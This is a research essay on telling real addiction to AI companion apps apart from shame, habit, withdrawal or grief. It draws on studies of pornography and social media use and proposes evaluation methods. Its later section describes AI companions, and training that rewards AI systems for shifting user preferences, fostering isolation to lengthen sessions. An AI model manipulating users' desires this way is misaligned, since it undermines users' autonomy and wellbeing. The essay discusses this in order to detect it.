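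Moral conflict and dysregulated use also occur together more often than they would by chance. *Profiles of problematic pornography use and religiosity-based moral incongruence* (Ince, Tiego and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,356 male pornography users in the United States and 944 in the United Kingdom, and grouped them by their patterns of answers.

| Group | Share of each sample | More distress and treatment-seeking? |
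|---|---|---|
| Raised religious moral conflict only | 4–8% | No |
| Raised problematic use only | 6–10% | Yes |
| Both | 6–8% | Yes |

At least four in ten of the men with raised moral conflict also had raised problematic use, compared with fewer than two in ten of all the men surveyed. Part of this overlap arises because Ince and colleagues counted frequent use as one sign of moral conflict. The overlap still makes it unsafe to reassure a user that the problem is only guilt.

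The last column fits poorly with the moral route, which predicts that men with moral conflict alone will be distressed. But these men came from the general public, and those who suffer most from guilt may be easier to find in a clinic or a church. *Identification and comprehensive characterization of moral disapproval and behavioral dysregulation-based pornography-use profiles* (2025), which used the same international survey as Bőthe and colleagues, also found two groups at increased risk of problematic use. One had some moral disapproval and the other had none, so people can lose control without thinking they are doing anything wrong.

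### Who calls themselves addicted

Széll, Pócs and colleagues (2026), in *Symptom-based and self-identified pornography involvement*, compared people's judgments of their own addiction with a symptom checklist. In 2018, 8,705 Hungarian adults answered ten questions about symptoms such as craving and failed attempts to cut down, then said whether they considered themselves addicted to pornography. Of the 270 who said yes, 118 had fewer than the four symptoms the study required for a disorder. Of the 419 who had at least four, 267 said they were not addicted.

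As a screening test for the checklist result, the self-label would have a specificity of about 99% but a sensitivity of only 36%. A regulator who counted only self-declared addicts would miss nearly two thirds of the people with several symptoms. The checklist can't diagnose addiction either, since Széll and colleagues borrowed its questions from the criteria for drug use disorders, but the gap between the self-label and the checklist is too large to ignore.

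The 118 people with the label but few symptoms stood out mainly for watching often and being men. The moral route predicts that they would be unusually religious, but greater religiosity went with having more symptoms. The survey did not measure moral disapproval directly, and few respondents were devout, so moral conflict may still explain some cases. But many of the 118 may have thought that anyone who watches that much must be an addict.

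Inferring a disorder from frequency alone is unreliable. Turner and colleagues cite a study of more than 8,000 German men in which 12.1% met an old cut-off for excessive sexual behavior, more than seven orgasms a week. In another German sample, only 3.2% of men and 1.8% of women had met the ICD-11 criteria in the past year. *International Sex Survey*, the published plan for the survey that Bőthe and colleagues later used, likewise warns that frequent pornography use may not be problematic.

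Even researchers who look beyond frequency get very different estimates. *Quantifying Opponent Process Dynamics in Pornography Use and Masturbation* (Henry, Pedersen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the International Sex Survey put the share of people with problematic pornography use across 42 countries at between 3.2% and 16.6%. The survey compared several questionnaires, which probably explains much of the range. In an app with a million users, that range would run from 32,000 to 166,000 people.

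### When a habit gets called an addiction

People may also overstate addiction because they have learned to call any frequent behavior an addiction. Anderson and Wood (2025), in *Overestimates of social media addiction are common but costly*, surveyed 380 American adults who used Instagram. Eighteen percent agreed at least somewhat that they were addicted to it, but only 2% reported symptoms that put them at risk of addiction. The gap is wide, though the exact ratio is uncertain because 2% is only about eight people. Anderson and Wood believe most of the others have a habit, meaning that a cue such as a spare minute in a queue makes them open the app without thinking.

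A second study, of 824 Instagram users, prompted some participants to think of their own use as an addiction. Those participants then felt less in control of their use and blamed themselves more for overusing Instagram. The experiment measured perceived control, and someone who feels less control could still go on to use Instagram less. But a person who believes they are addicted may well give up on simple remedies, such as turning off notifications, that would break a habit.

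This is a reason to keep the word "addiction" out of a questionnaire until the end. It is also a reason to doubt the advice people get from chatbots. Some companion users in the Elon survey had asked an AI to assess their use, and a chatbot that readily calls people dependent could weaken their confidence that they can cut down. The company can still be at fault, since a habit can take up hours people would rather spend on other things, and a company can set out to create one.

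### Shame about loving a chatbot

Moral conflict can have sources other than religion. Huțul, Huțul and Holman (2024), in *The Social Representations of Pornography Consumers Among Individuals in Romantic Relationships*, argue that people who engage in a practice their society treats as taboo may absorb that judgment and feel that they are doing wrong. Romance with an AI is also stigmatized, so shame could plausibly inflate users' reports of addiction to AI companions too, though the evidence so far concerns pornography.

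Suppose Grace, who is married, spends fifteen minutes a night with an AI boyfriend. She thinks this is pathetic and disloyal. She has deleted and reinstalled the app three times, and she tells a researcher that she is addicted. Victor has an AI wife and tells everyone about her. He means to stop chatting at midnight but is usually still talking at three, and his employer has warned him twice about falling asleep at work. When the researcher asks whether he is addicted, he laughs and says he is in love.

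A survey that relies on self-labels would count Grace but miss Victor. He loses control several nights a week, which does some harm to his job, and his lack of shame isn't evidence otherwise. Stein, Palk and Kendler (2021), in *What is a mental disorder*, make a similar distinction for pornography. They doubt that someone who watches compulsively but can keep it to home has a disorder. They are more inclined to see one in a person who cannot keep from watching at work.

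Grace's case is hard to classify because she has failed to quit three times, so her control may be impaired, but fifteen minutes a night has done her little harm apart from the guilt. If all of her distress comes from disapproval, she would not qualify for a diagnosis under the reasoning behind the ICD-11's rule, but she may still need help. Ince and colleagues report suggestions that cognitive behavioral therapy may suit people whose pornography use is out of control, while acceptance and commitment therapy, which helps people live with difficult feelings and act on their values, may suit those in moral conflict. Grace might also decide that the guilt is justified and that she should talk to her husband.

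The opposite error is to attribute every report of addiction to shame. For *Impulsivity and Emotional Dysregulation in Distress and Self-Perceived Pornography Addiction*, Huţul, Huţul and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,620 Romanians and found that feeling addicted to pornography was also related to impulsivity and difficulty managing emotions. Companion users with these difficulties may be describing a real struggle when they call themselves addicted, even if they are also embarrassed.

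Shame can also distort a comparison between two versions of an app. If a company adds erotic chat and reports of addiction rise, the new version may have made the app harder to leave, or users may be calling themselves addicted because they are ashamed of the chat. Random assignment can't separate these explanations, because the new version could cause both changes. The evaluator should ask users in both groups whether they disapprove of their own use, and check whether missed bedtimes and failed attempts to cut down increased even among those who see nothing wrong with it.

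### What happens when people stop

Some self-described chatbot addicts on Reddit reported withdrawal, and in pornography research, the recollections of people who tried to stop suggest that it is common. Fernandez and colleagues cite a survey of Polish students in which 72.2% of the 2,169 who had tried to abstain recalled at least one withdrawal-like symptom. But the most common symptom was erotic dreams, and the students could not know how they would have felt if they had kept watching pornography.

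Fernandez and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 176 students at a Malaysian university who watched pornography at least three times a week. They asked 86 of them to try to abstain for seven days and told the other 90 to carry on as usual. Every night, everyone rated their craving, their good and bad moods, and symptoms adapted from a scale for people giving up smoking. The group that tried to abstain watched pornography 0.27 times a day on average, compared with 0.93 in the other group.

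The two groups did not differ significantly on any of these measures. Bad moods and withdrawal symptoms declined in both groups over the week, probably because people tend to report fewer complaints when researchers ask them repeatedly. Without the second group, the trial might have seemed to show that giving up pornography makes people happier.

The trial is weaker evidence about people with serious problems, because only 15% of the students scored above the suggested clinical cut-off for problematic use and only 10% wanted to quit completely. It was also too small to detect modest effects reliably, and nearly half of the abstinence group watched at least once during the week.

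A further, unplanned analysis looked at students with relatively high problem scores. Among those who usually watched every day or more, abstainers had stronger cravings than students who kept watching, but among those who usually watched three times a week, abstainers had weaker cravings. Fernandez and colleagues rightly treat this as a lead for later studies, since the trial had little statistical power to test such combinations. The stronger cravings could also be ordinary sexual desire.

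Over four weeks, Henry and colleagues surveyed 22 pornography users up to five times a day and again after each sexual episode. Most of the participants came from a Reddit forum for people trying to quit. Among those who strongly disapproved of using pornography, mood fell and shame rose after use, then both returned to their usual levels. Mood did not fall among those with little disapproval, though many of them also reported some shame and trouble thinking clearly. The two groups had almost the same average score for problematic use, but episodes with pornography lasted an average of 26 minutes in the disapproving group and 62 in the other.

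This study was tiny, and participants skipped most of the surveys. It also didn't test abstinence, because nobody had to stop. Still, its timing data suggest a way to tell shame from withdrawal. Shame is strongest just after use and then fades, while withdrawal should set in the longer someone goes without use and lift when they resume. A questionnaire that asks only whether someone feels bad when they aren't chatting won't distinguish the two.

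Withdrawal is a weak criterion for companions because many people never go without them and so can't report it accurately. As Fernandez and colleagues point out, asking people whether they feel agitated when they can't watch pornography means little if they can always watch it. Daniel, who role-plays for nine hours a day, may never have stopped for long enough to find out. An evaluator who wants to measure withdrawal should ask a randomly chosen half of a group of heavy users to stay off the app for a week, much as researchers have paid people to leave social media, and survey everyone daily. Feeling no worse after stopping wouldn't prove that people are in control, because they may still go back against their own intentions.

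### Grief when a companion changes

Companion users can also lose what they care about without stopping their use. In February 2023, the company behind Replika, an app in which each user has a single long-term companion, removed erotic role-play. Many users felt that the personality they knew had gone. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas and colleagues (2024) found that users who no longer saw their companion as the same one mourned the old version and valued the new one less. Withdrawal from chatting can't explain this, because users could still chat as much as they liked, though some may have missed the erotic role-play itself.

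Something similar happened in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5. Some users said they had lost a friend or partner, and the company soon restored the old model for paying subscribers. Anyone who only needed a chatbot to talk to could use the newer one in the same window, but these users complained that it was a different one.

Distress when an app closes is harder to interpret, because the user loses the activity and the companion together. *Deletion, departure, death* (Banks, 2024) surveyed 58 users of Soulmate, a companion app that shut down in September 2023. Some were indifferent, while others felt as if someone they loved had died. A user who mainly missed the activity could have switched to another app and felt better within days, whereas a grieving user might have found that a new character made the loss feel worse.

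Stein, Palk and Kendler describe sadness after a loss, such as the death of a parent, as generally an appropriate response and not a dysfunction. A user can be sad about losing a chatbot whether or not it had feelings, because the user has lost a daily confidant and a shared history, though some people will deny that this is comparable to losing a parent. Grief can still become an illness. The DSM-5 dropped a rule that had kept clinicians from diagnosing major depression in many recently bereaved people. Someone who can't get out of bed months after an app closes may need treatment for depression, but that would not make them an addict.

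If evaluators record grief as withdrawal, they will mistake attachment for addiction and treat a loss that the company caused as the user's disorder. They should count grief separately, as a foreseeable harm of changing or shutting down a companion.

### Questions that separate shame, withdrawal and grief

Everyone should first answer the earlier questions about impaired control, whether or not they seem troubled by their use. The questions below then help explain their answers.

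| Question | How to read the answer |
|---|---|
| What would you change about your use, if anything, and why? | "I'm too tired to work" describes damage. "It's pathetic" describes shame. |
| How wrong do you think it is for you to use a companion in this way? (1 to 7) | A high score means that guilt may be inflating other answers. It does not show that the person is in control. |
| If nobody would ever know or mind, would you still want to cut down? | "No" suggests fear of other people's opinions. "Yes" may reflect damage or a private moral belief. |
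| How do you usually feel just after a chat, and how do you feel the next day? | Feeling bad at once and better by morning fits shame. |
| When did you last go two days without chatting? How did you feel each day, and when you went back? | Distress that grows and then lifts on returning fits withdrawal. Someone who has never gone without can't say. |
| If your companion changed or disappeared: would another one that was just as good to talk to have made up for it? | "Yes" suggests that the person missed the activity. "No" suggests grief. |
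| Do you consider yourself addicted? What do you mean by that? | Ask this last, and never use the answer alone. |

Grace would probably tell the researcher that her use is very wrong and that she feels worst just after a chat. She might hesitate when asked whether she would still want to cut down if nobody would ever know. If she says no, she mainly fears being found out. If she says yes because she thinks she is betraying her husband, she is going back every night to something she believes she should give up. She may not have a disorder, but an app that keeps drawing her back is working against her judgment, provided she would stand by that judgment after thinking it over.

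## Testing whether use matches what people choose on reflection

Grace has deleted her companion app three times and reinstalled it each time. Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, an approach called revealed preference. By that measure, her nightly chats show that she wants the app, but she also chose to delete it. She looks like a satisfied customer in the company's logs because they record every minute she spends in the app but not the evenings when she was glad to be without it.

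### Endorsed desires and broken plans

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) offers a way to describe Grace's conflict. People have desires, and they also have desires about which of those should move them to act. Grace wants to chat, but she also wants not to act on that desire. On Frankfurt's account, people govern themselves when they act on a desire that they want to act on.

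Frankfurt compares two drug addicts with equally strong cravings. One hates the craving and takes the drug anyway, while the other is happy to act on it. Neither can stop, but only the first acts against his own will. Frankfurt also describes a being that has desires but doesn't care which ones it acts on. Many companion users may be similar because they have never thought about how much they want to chat, and may form an opinion only when a researcher asks.

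The philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is still a desire, so it isn't clear why it should have more authority than the desire it is about. Grace's wish to stop could come from shame that she would reject if she thought about it. An evaluator should therefore look for her reflective preference, which is what she would choose for herself after informed thought, at a time when she isn't tempted.

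Economists describe a similar conflict as one between a person's plans and what they do when the time comes. In the standard model of present bias, which David Laibson popularized in 1997, a person choosing now values the options as:

*U* = *u*₀ + β(δ*u*₁ + δ²*u*₂ + δ³*u*₃ + …)

Here *u*₀ is the enjoyment or cost now, and *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on are the enjoyment or cost in later periods. The number δ discounts each period a little more than the one before. The number β, which is below 1 for a present-biased person, reduces the weight of all later periods.

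Victor, for example, keeps breaking his plan to stop talking to his AI wife at midnight. Suppose that another hour gives him enjoyment worth 6 and tiredness the next day worth −10. Let β be 0.5 and δ be 1, since the delay is short. At breakfast, both are in the future, so he values the hour at 0.5 × (6 − 10) = −2 and plans to stop. At midnight, the enjoyment is immediate, so he values the same hour at 6 − 0.5 × 10 = 1 and carries on. He makes the same calculation at one and at two, and goes to bed when he is so sleepy that he would get less than 5 in enjoyment from another hour.

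If Victor knows he will do this, he should want a commitment device, a limit he sets in advance on his own later behavior. If he believes every morning that tonight will be different, he will see no need for one. So a user who turns down a limit may have no problem, or may have one he hasn't noticed.

### Paying people to use their phones less

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) measured how much social media use exceeds what people would choose in advance. They define addiction as a combination of habit formation and poor self-control. In their model, temptation adds γ to the value of each unit of use at the moment of choosing. Victor's γ would be 5 an hour, because an hour that leaves him 4 worse off seems at midnight to leave him 1 better off. Use also builds a stock of habit that makes later use more appealing. If *s* is the stock and *x* is current use, the stock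 in the next period is ρ(*s* + *x*). With ρ at 0.5, an extra hour now adds half an hour to the next period's stock and a quarter of an hour to the one after.

The experiment ran from March to July 2020. The researchers recruited American adults with Android phones through Facebook and Instagram ads that did not mention phone use, and analyzed data from the 1,933 who finished. An app called Phone Dashboard recorded the time participants spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which averaged 153 minutes a day at the start.

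Allcott and colleagues gave a randomly chosen 60% of participants a tool for setting daily limits on each app. New limits took effect the next day. Some people could override a limit immediately, some had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes, and some could not override it at all. Separately, the researchers paid a randomly chosen quarter of participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks.

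| | Offered limits | Paid to cut down |
|---|---|---|
| Change in daily use | −22 minutes (16%) over 12 weeks | −56 minutes (39%) while the payments lasted |
| Later change | Still −19 minutes in the last week, with limits available | −19 minutes in the next three weeks, then −12 minutes in the three after that |

After the payments ended, the paid group still used the apps 19 minutes less, and later 12 minutes less, so the earlier reduction had weakened a habit. Limits were optional, but 89% set one that would have restricted their usual use, and 78% still had one in the final weeks. On average, people gave up $4.20 to keep the limit-setting tool for three weeks, although resolving to use their phones less would have been free.

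From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that people would use the apps 48 minutes less a day, or 31%, if they had no self-control problems. The effect of the limits accounts for 22 of those minutes, and habit accounts for the rest, because each lapse leads to more use later. They don't treat habit itself as a problem, since people can form habits they are glad to have.

The 31% estimate depends on a model with simplifying assumptions, though most alternatives the researchers tried gave higher figures. The participants were volunteers in the first months of the pandemic, and the surveys guided them through setting limits that matched their ideal use. Earlier research found that people sometimes accept commitment devices because they are confused or want to please the experimenter. That is less likely here because participants kept their limits for weeks, and those who used the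 limits more also tended to report more desire to cut down.

Individuals also differ widely from the average. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report in the policy brief *Digital addiction* that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. They also warn that people can overuse a product and still benefit from it. They estimate that overuse cost the average person about $4.62 over three weeks, which is small compared with what people usually demand to give up a platform completely.

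### What changes when people take a break

Someone who has used a product every day for years may not know what life would be like without it. Researchers can find out by paying people to stop using it. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment of this kind, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. A randomly chosen 27% left the platform for the six weeks before the 2020 US election. The others left for only the first week, so everyone knew they were in a study about taking a break.

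The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from the average. These effects are small compared with the 0.27 improvement in emotional state from the average psychological intervention. The Instagram effect was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they had tested. People who left Facebook spent most of the time they saved on other phone apps, and people who left Instagram spent all of it that way. The experiment therefore mainly compared these platforms with other apps. A similar experiment with Character.AI would have the same flaw if users moved to ChatGPT during the break.

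The newest experiment was published in November. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of such services, including most of the obvious substitutes for ChatGPT.

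The fourteen-day group became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and met more people in person. Two weeks after the break, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. However, the break had no significant effect on emotional state. Some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead of using a chatbot.

It is less clear whether participants used AI less afterwards. Two weeks later, the fourteen-day group reported less use than the one-day group, but ChatGPT records shared by 326 people showed no significant difference. People may have overestimated how much they had changed. More people also dropped out of the one-day group, although Zhao and colleagues got similar results for loneliness at the end of the break when they adjusted for this.

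We can learn little from these results about giving up a companion. About 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of conversation topics. Even if losing a writing assistant leads people to talk to colleagues, losing a confidant might leave them with nobody to talk to.

The evidence on long-term companion use is observational. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI for about a year and linked sustained companionship to less contact with people and, in turn, lower well-being. Only 439 of the original 1,182 users answered the second survey, and 108 of those 439 had stopped using chatbots. Those 108 chose to leave, so they may differ from the users who stayed in ways that also affect well-being.

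An evaluator needs to know what people choose after a break from use, as well as how they felt during it, because even a good experiment on well-being would not establish what people want. A woman might reasonably accept slightly more anxiety to see photographs of her grandchildren.

### Products that people wish did not exist

In most of these experiments, one person leaves a platform while their friends stay. This can make leaving look worse than it would be if everyone left. In a UK government trial described in EMARKETER's *Teen social media restrictions improved health despite social tradeoffs*, participants who relied on Snapchat as their main way to reach friends felt the most disconnected.

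In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) separated the value of using a platform from the value of its existence. They asked more than 1,000 US college students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. A computer would then draw a random offer, and a student could receive it only if it was at least the amount they had named. Since naming a higher amount couldn't raise the offer, students had a reason to answer honestly.

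The researchers then asked how much the student would want to be paid to leave if all the other participating students at their university had also been asked to leave for money. Finally, they asked how the student valued deactivating the accounts of everyone taking part, including their own. The table shows the averages for each platform's users.

| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
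| Only the student leaves | Needs to receive $55 | Needs to receive $47 |
| The student leaves after the others have been asked to leave | Needs to receive $39 | Needs to receive $37 |
| All participating students leave together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

On average, TikTok users wanted $55 to give up the app for four weeks while everyone else kept it, but they would pay $24 for everyone to give it up. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people use a product they would prefer didn't exist. In their model, the payment a user needs to leave alone equals the value of the product's existence minus the value of being a non-user while others use it. For TikTok, 55 = −24 − (−79), so the average user would be $79 worse off being without the app while everyone else had it than if no one had it.

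A person with perfect self-control can still end up using a platform they wish didn't exist. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) asked students who felt this way about a platform why they stayed on it. Fear of missing out was the main reason for 40% of these TikTok users and 76% of these Instagram users. Only 5% of students said they would prefer a world without map apps, so the students weren't simply expressing a dislike of technology.

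The amounts are uncertain because only about half of the students who started the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and those asked about Instagram put the chance of the mass deactivation happening at only about 45%. Students who thought it more likely placed an even lower value on the platform's existence, so doubt about the offer probably didn't cause the result.

This trap should be much weaker for AI companions. If Omar's colleagues all get companions, he doesn't miss any messages by not having one. But widespread use could still harm non-users. A teenager whose friends spend their evenings with chatbots has fewer people to call, and may get a chatbot for that reason. She might then prefer that nobody had one. Researchers could test this by repeating the three valuations in a school where many students use companions.

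A companion can also trap one person over time. If Omar has confided in a companion every day for a year, he might demand $300 to give it up for a month, partly because he would grieve its loss. He might demand that much even if he would prefer never to have started. An evaluator should therefore also ask whether he would still have started, knowing what he knows now.

### Tests for a companion

An evaluator can adapt these experiments to a companion app, preferably with access to its logs. The simplest is to offer a random half of users a daily limit that takes effect the next day. The app should make the offer when they aren't chatting and help them choose a limit, because people rarely use tools hidden in a settings menu. When a user reaches the limit, the app should end the chat without having the character plead for more time. It should let users extend the limit after a few minutes'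 wait, so that someone who has had a terrible day can still talk. Allcott and colleagues argue that if temptation fades quickly, even a short delay brings the choice closer to what the person prefers.

If people keep their limits for months and are happier with their use, the time they cut was probably time they didn't want to spend. The evaluator should check that they haven't just moved to another chatbot. In the 2020 experiment, about half of the time saved by limits went to other phone apps.

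The evaluator should also ask users at the start of each week how much they expect to chat and how much they would ideally chat, then compare both answers with the logs. The ideal matters more, because most people in *Digital Addiction* knew roughly how much they would use their phones and wished it were less. People without limits or payments underestimated their future use by only about 4%, although the paper attributes 31% of use to poor self-control, so comparing only predictions with actual use would have missed nearly all of the problem. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) asks users about spending more time with the companion than they initially intended, but they may not remember accurately what they intended.

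To measure regret, the evaluator can send users a short message the next afternoon. Allcott and colleagues texted participants three times a week with questions about the past day, such as whether they had used their phones mindlessly. The evaluator could ask companion users, "Knowing how today has gone, would you have chatted longer, less or the same amount last night?" The evaluator, not the companion, should send the question, since users may not want to hurt the companion's feelings. It should also go to people who skipped a chat, because they may regret that too. Answers about shame need separate treatment, as in Grace's case.

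The last experiment measures how much users would have to be paid to go a month without the companion, using random offers as Bursztyn and colleagues did. Researchers randomly assign users to take a break of either a month or a day, and ask both groups for their price before the break and again a month later. Suppose Omar is in the month-long group and his price falls from $100 to $40, while the other group's average stays near $100. He may have found life without the companion easier than he feared, or his habit may have weakened. Neither is enough to condemn the product, since someone who misses a month at the gym may also want to go less. But if he doesn't go back to the companion and says he is glad he stopped, that is strong evidence that his earlier use did not match what he prefers on reflection.

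Sunstein (2026) reports in *Social media, wasting time, and product traps* that people demand far more to stop using social media than they would pay to use it. The evaluator should therefore also ask what users would pay to keep the companion. *PRISM-X* (2026) shows how to do this for AI assistants. Participants named the most they would pay for a weekly subscription, and received access at cost price if their bid was high enough. A poor user may accept $40 to give up something that a rich user would not give up for $400, so prices are most informative when the evaluator compares each person's answers over time.

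| Measure | Result that counts against the product | Result that counts for it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-set limits | Many users set limits, keep them for months and are happier with their use | After a fair offer, few users want limits, and their use is close to their ideal |
| Ideal and actual use | Actual use stays well above the ideal, especially among heavy users | Actual use is close to the ideal, even if it is high |
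| Regret the next day | Users often wish they had stopped earlier, and more so after long chats | Users are as glad of long chats as of short ones |
| Price before and after a break | The price falls much more than in the one-day group, and users are glad to stay away | The price holds up, and users who return still think weeks later that they were right to |

Ana plans her four hours of writing a day and doesn't regret them, so they would count in the product's favor. Maria's extra ten minutes would count against Maria's product because she meant to spend them on something else, and they add up to 50 hours a year if she overstays on 300 nights. The evaluator should report the heaviest users' results separately.

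People in crisis should not take part in the break, and anyone should be able to end it early. The evaluator should ask for the final price at the end of the month, because a price given in the first few days may reflect withdrawal or grief.

Users can also judge a single feature in advance. Allcott and colleagues call a feature addictive if people would choose ahead of time not to have it, even though they use it in the moment. A merely engaging feature makes people want to allow themselves more time. Maria's app could ask new users whether they want the character to sound hurt when they leave, and let them change their answer later. If most say no, the developer can't claim that the feature gives users what they want.

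### When the companion changes what users want

A companion could pass all these tests by changing its users. Victor has talked to his AI wife every night for two years. If the companion often tells him that his friends don't understand him, he may come to believe this and sincerely want to spend his evenings with it. He would then set no limit and feel no regret. In Frankfurt's terms, he would endorse his desire, but the product would have helped create that endorsement.

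Training can lead an AI system to change users' preferences even when its developers don't intend it. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues model users whose preferences change and can be influenced by an AI system. They show that if developers assume preferences are fixed, training can reward the system for shifting them toward whatever is easier to satisfy. They also compare eight definitions of what such a system should aim for, and find that each either allows unwanted influence or is too cautious.

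An evaluator can still detect some of this influence by recording what people want before they start using the companion. New users could say how many evenings a week they want to spend with friends and what they would not want the app to do. If the company gives a random half of them access six months before the rest, and only the early group comes to want fewer evenings with friends, the companion probably caused the change.

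That doesn't make the change bad. A shy man may discover that he enjoys solitude, and people go to therapy partly to want different things. Always giving priority to the earlier preference would stop anyone from learning. A more useful standard, proposed by the philosopher John Christman, is whether the person would have resisted the change had they paid attention to how it was happening. The evaluator could show Victor the messages about his friends and any evidence that the company favored such messages because they lengthened sessions, then ask him again after a month's break. If he objects, his earlier contentment is weak evidence for the product.

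Victor may say that he is happy anyway. His answer would deserve some weight, but the companion may have shaped how he reacts to the messages. If it has, the evaluator should rely more on evidence that doesn't depend on his approval, such as his sleep, his job and whether he still has friends.

### The charge of paternalism

An evaluator who sides with Victor's plan at breakfast against his choice at midnight seems to be acting paternalistically, overriding his choice for his own good. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden argued in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016) that economists have no good reason to assume that people have a rational self with consistent preferences beneath their mistakes. By that argument, the evaluator has no good reason to assume that Victor's plan at breakfast reflects his real preferences better than his choice at midnight does.

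Plans can also be worse than the choices that break them. Omar may decide in the morning to chat less, then get bad news at work that he couldn't consider when he made the plan. Someone like Grace may plan to quit only because she is ashamed.

These are good reasons not to treat every broken plan as a failure of self-control, and to ask people again the next day and after a break, when they know both what they planned and what happened. If Omar is glad he talked for an extra hour, the evaluator should count that hour in the product's favor. If Victor breaks the same plan every night and regrets it every afternoon, it is hard to say that counting those nights against the product imposes someone else's values on him.

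Some measures that could follow the evaluation don't overrule users. Users can set limits for themselves. If a regulator makes the developer remove the hurt goodbyes from Maria's app, the rule restricts the company, and Maria can still stay as long as she likes. Some users may enjoy a character who is sad to see them go, and the developer could let them turn the feature on.

A compulsory daily cap is much harder to justify. It would cut time that Ana wants to spend, and in the 2020 experiment more than a fifth of participants had little overuse to prevent. Allcott and colleagues therefore favor tools that let people choose how much help they need. They also suggest default limits that users can adjust or turn off, which would reach people who don't realize they have a problem.

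The objection is weaker for adolescents, whose choices parents and schools already restrict. But tests of what people choose on reflection are also less informative for this group. Allcott and colleagues note that adolescents may not yet have settled views about how much social media is good for them, and so may show little demand for limits. If few 14-year-olds want a limit on their use of a companion, a regulator shouldn't treat that as evidence in the company's favor.

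## Comparing how much users want a companion with how much they like it

Asking what people would choose on reflection works badly for users who have no settled view, and for users like Victor, whose view the companion may have shaped. An evaluator can also compare how strongly users feel drawn to a companion with how much they enjoy it. Psychologists call these wanting and liking. The two usually go together, since people mostly seek out what they enjoy. But if a companion makes users want it more without making them enjoy it more, their growing use is poor evidence that it serves them.

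### Wanting and liking in drug research

The psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge built a theory of addiction on this distinction in 1993. The usual explanation at the time was that people first take drugs for pleasure and later to avoid withdrawal. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, recall that this didn't explain addiction to nicotine, which gives little pleasure, or to cocaine, which causes only weak withdrawal. It also didn't explain why many people relapse months after their withdrawal has ended.

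Their alternative began with experiments on rats. Most researchers then believed the brain chemical dopamine produced pleasure. Berridge and colleagues tested this by watching rats' faces, because rats lick their lips at sweet tastes, much as human babies do. Rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant brain areas never ate voluntarily, but they still licked their lips when researchers put something sweet in their mouths, so they liked sugar without wanting it. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more eagerly, but they showed no more enjoyment of it.

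According to the theory, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system of vulnerable people more reactive to the drug and to reminders of it. This raises wanting, sometimes for years, but it doesn't raise liking, and liking doesn't have to fall either. Robinson and Berridge cite a ten-year study in which people who developed alcohol use disorder wanted alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high. An evaluator should therefore look for a widening gap between wanting and liking, not only for users who have stopped enjoying the product.

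Wanting in this sense can also be unconscious. In one experiment that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users could press one button for a very weak dose of cocaine or another for a placebo. They pressed the cocaine button more often but insisted that both were placebos and that they had tried them equally, so a questionnaire would not have detected their preference.

### Gaming, social media and pornography

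Robinson and Berridge developed their theory to explain drug addiction. They now think it also fits some people with behavioral addictions, partly because Parkinson's medicines that stimulate dopamine receptors can trigger compulsive gambling, shopping or pornography use. These cases show that people can want a behavior excessively, but they don't show that a website or a game can cause such wanting without the medicine.

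The best-known evidence on pornography comes from a brain-imaging study, *Neural Correlates of Sexual Cue Reactivity*, in which Voon, Mole and colleagues (2014) showed videos to 19 men with compulsive sexual behavior and 19 men without it. Explicit videos aroused significantly more desire in the men with compulsive behavior (p = 0.032), but the difference in liking narrowly missed significance (p = 0.079), so the contrast between desire and liking is fragile. With milder erotic clips, the men with compulsive behavior reported more liking but no more desire than the other men, which the theory does not predict.

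Other imaging studies have looked at anticipation, which comes before any pleasure and so is closer to wanting. In *Persistent appetitive memory in problematic pornography users*, Kampa, Krikova and colleagues (2026) cite a 2017 study by Gola and colleagues as evidence that problematic users anticipate pornography more strongly than other people do. In their own experiment, 58 men learned to associate geometric shapes with pornographic, gaming or money images, then saw the shapes without the images. About a week later, the 23 men with pathological use still responded more strongly to the pornography shape in a brain region that helps assign value to rewards. Kampa and colleagues conclude that problematic pornography use is a behavioral addiction. The lasting response fits the theory, but these men might also have responded strongly because they enjoy pornography more.

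Research on gaming has produced conflicting findings. *From game engagement to craving responses* (2023) describes research in which players with stronger craving and worse symptoms also got more pleasure from their games, and another study in which obsessive players enjoyed gaming less.

Surveys covering many behaviors fit the theory better. File, Bőthe and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Impulsivity and Reward Deficiency in “Liking” and “Wanting”*, surveyed 749 adults about four kinds of drug and ten behaviors, including gaming and pornography use. Wanting rose with the severity of people's problems, while liking did not change. However, the survey measured wanting by asking how much willpower people would need to hold back, which is almost a question about impaired control, so some of the link with problematic use comes from the wording. Ihssen and Wadsley (2021), in *A reward and incentive-sensitization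 perspective on compulsive use of social networking sites*, likewise found that wanting predicted problematic use and frequent checking, while liking did not.

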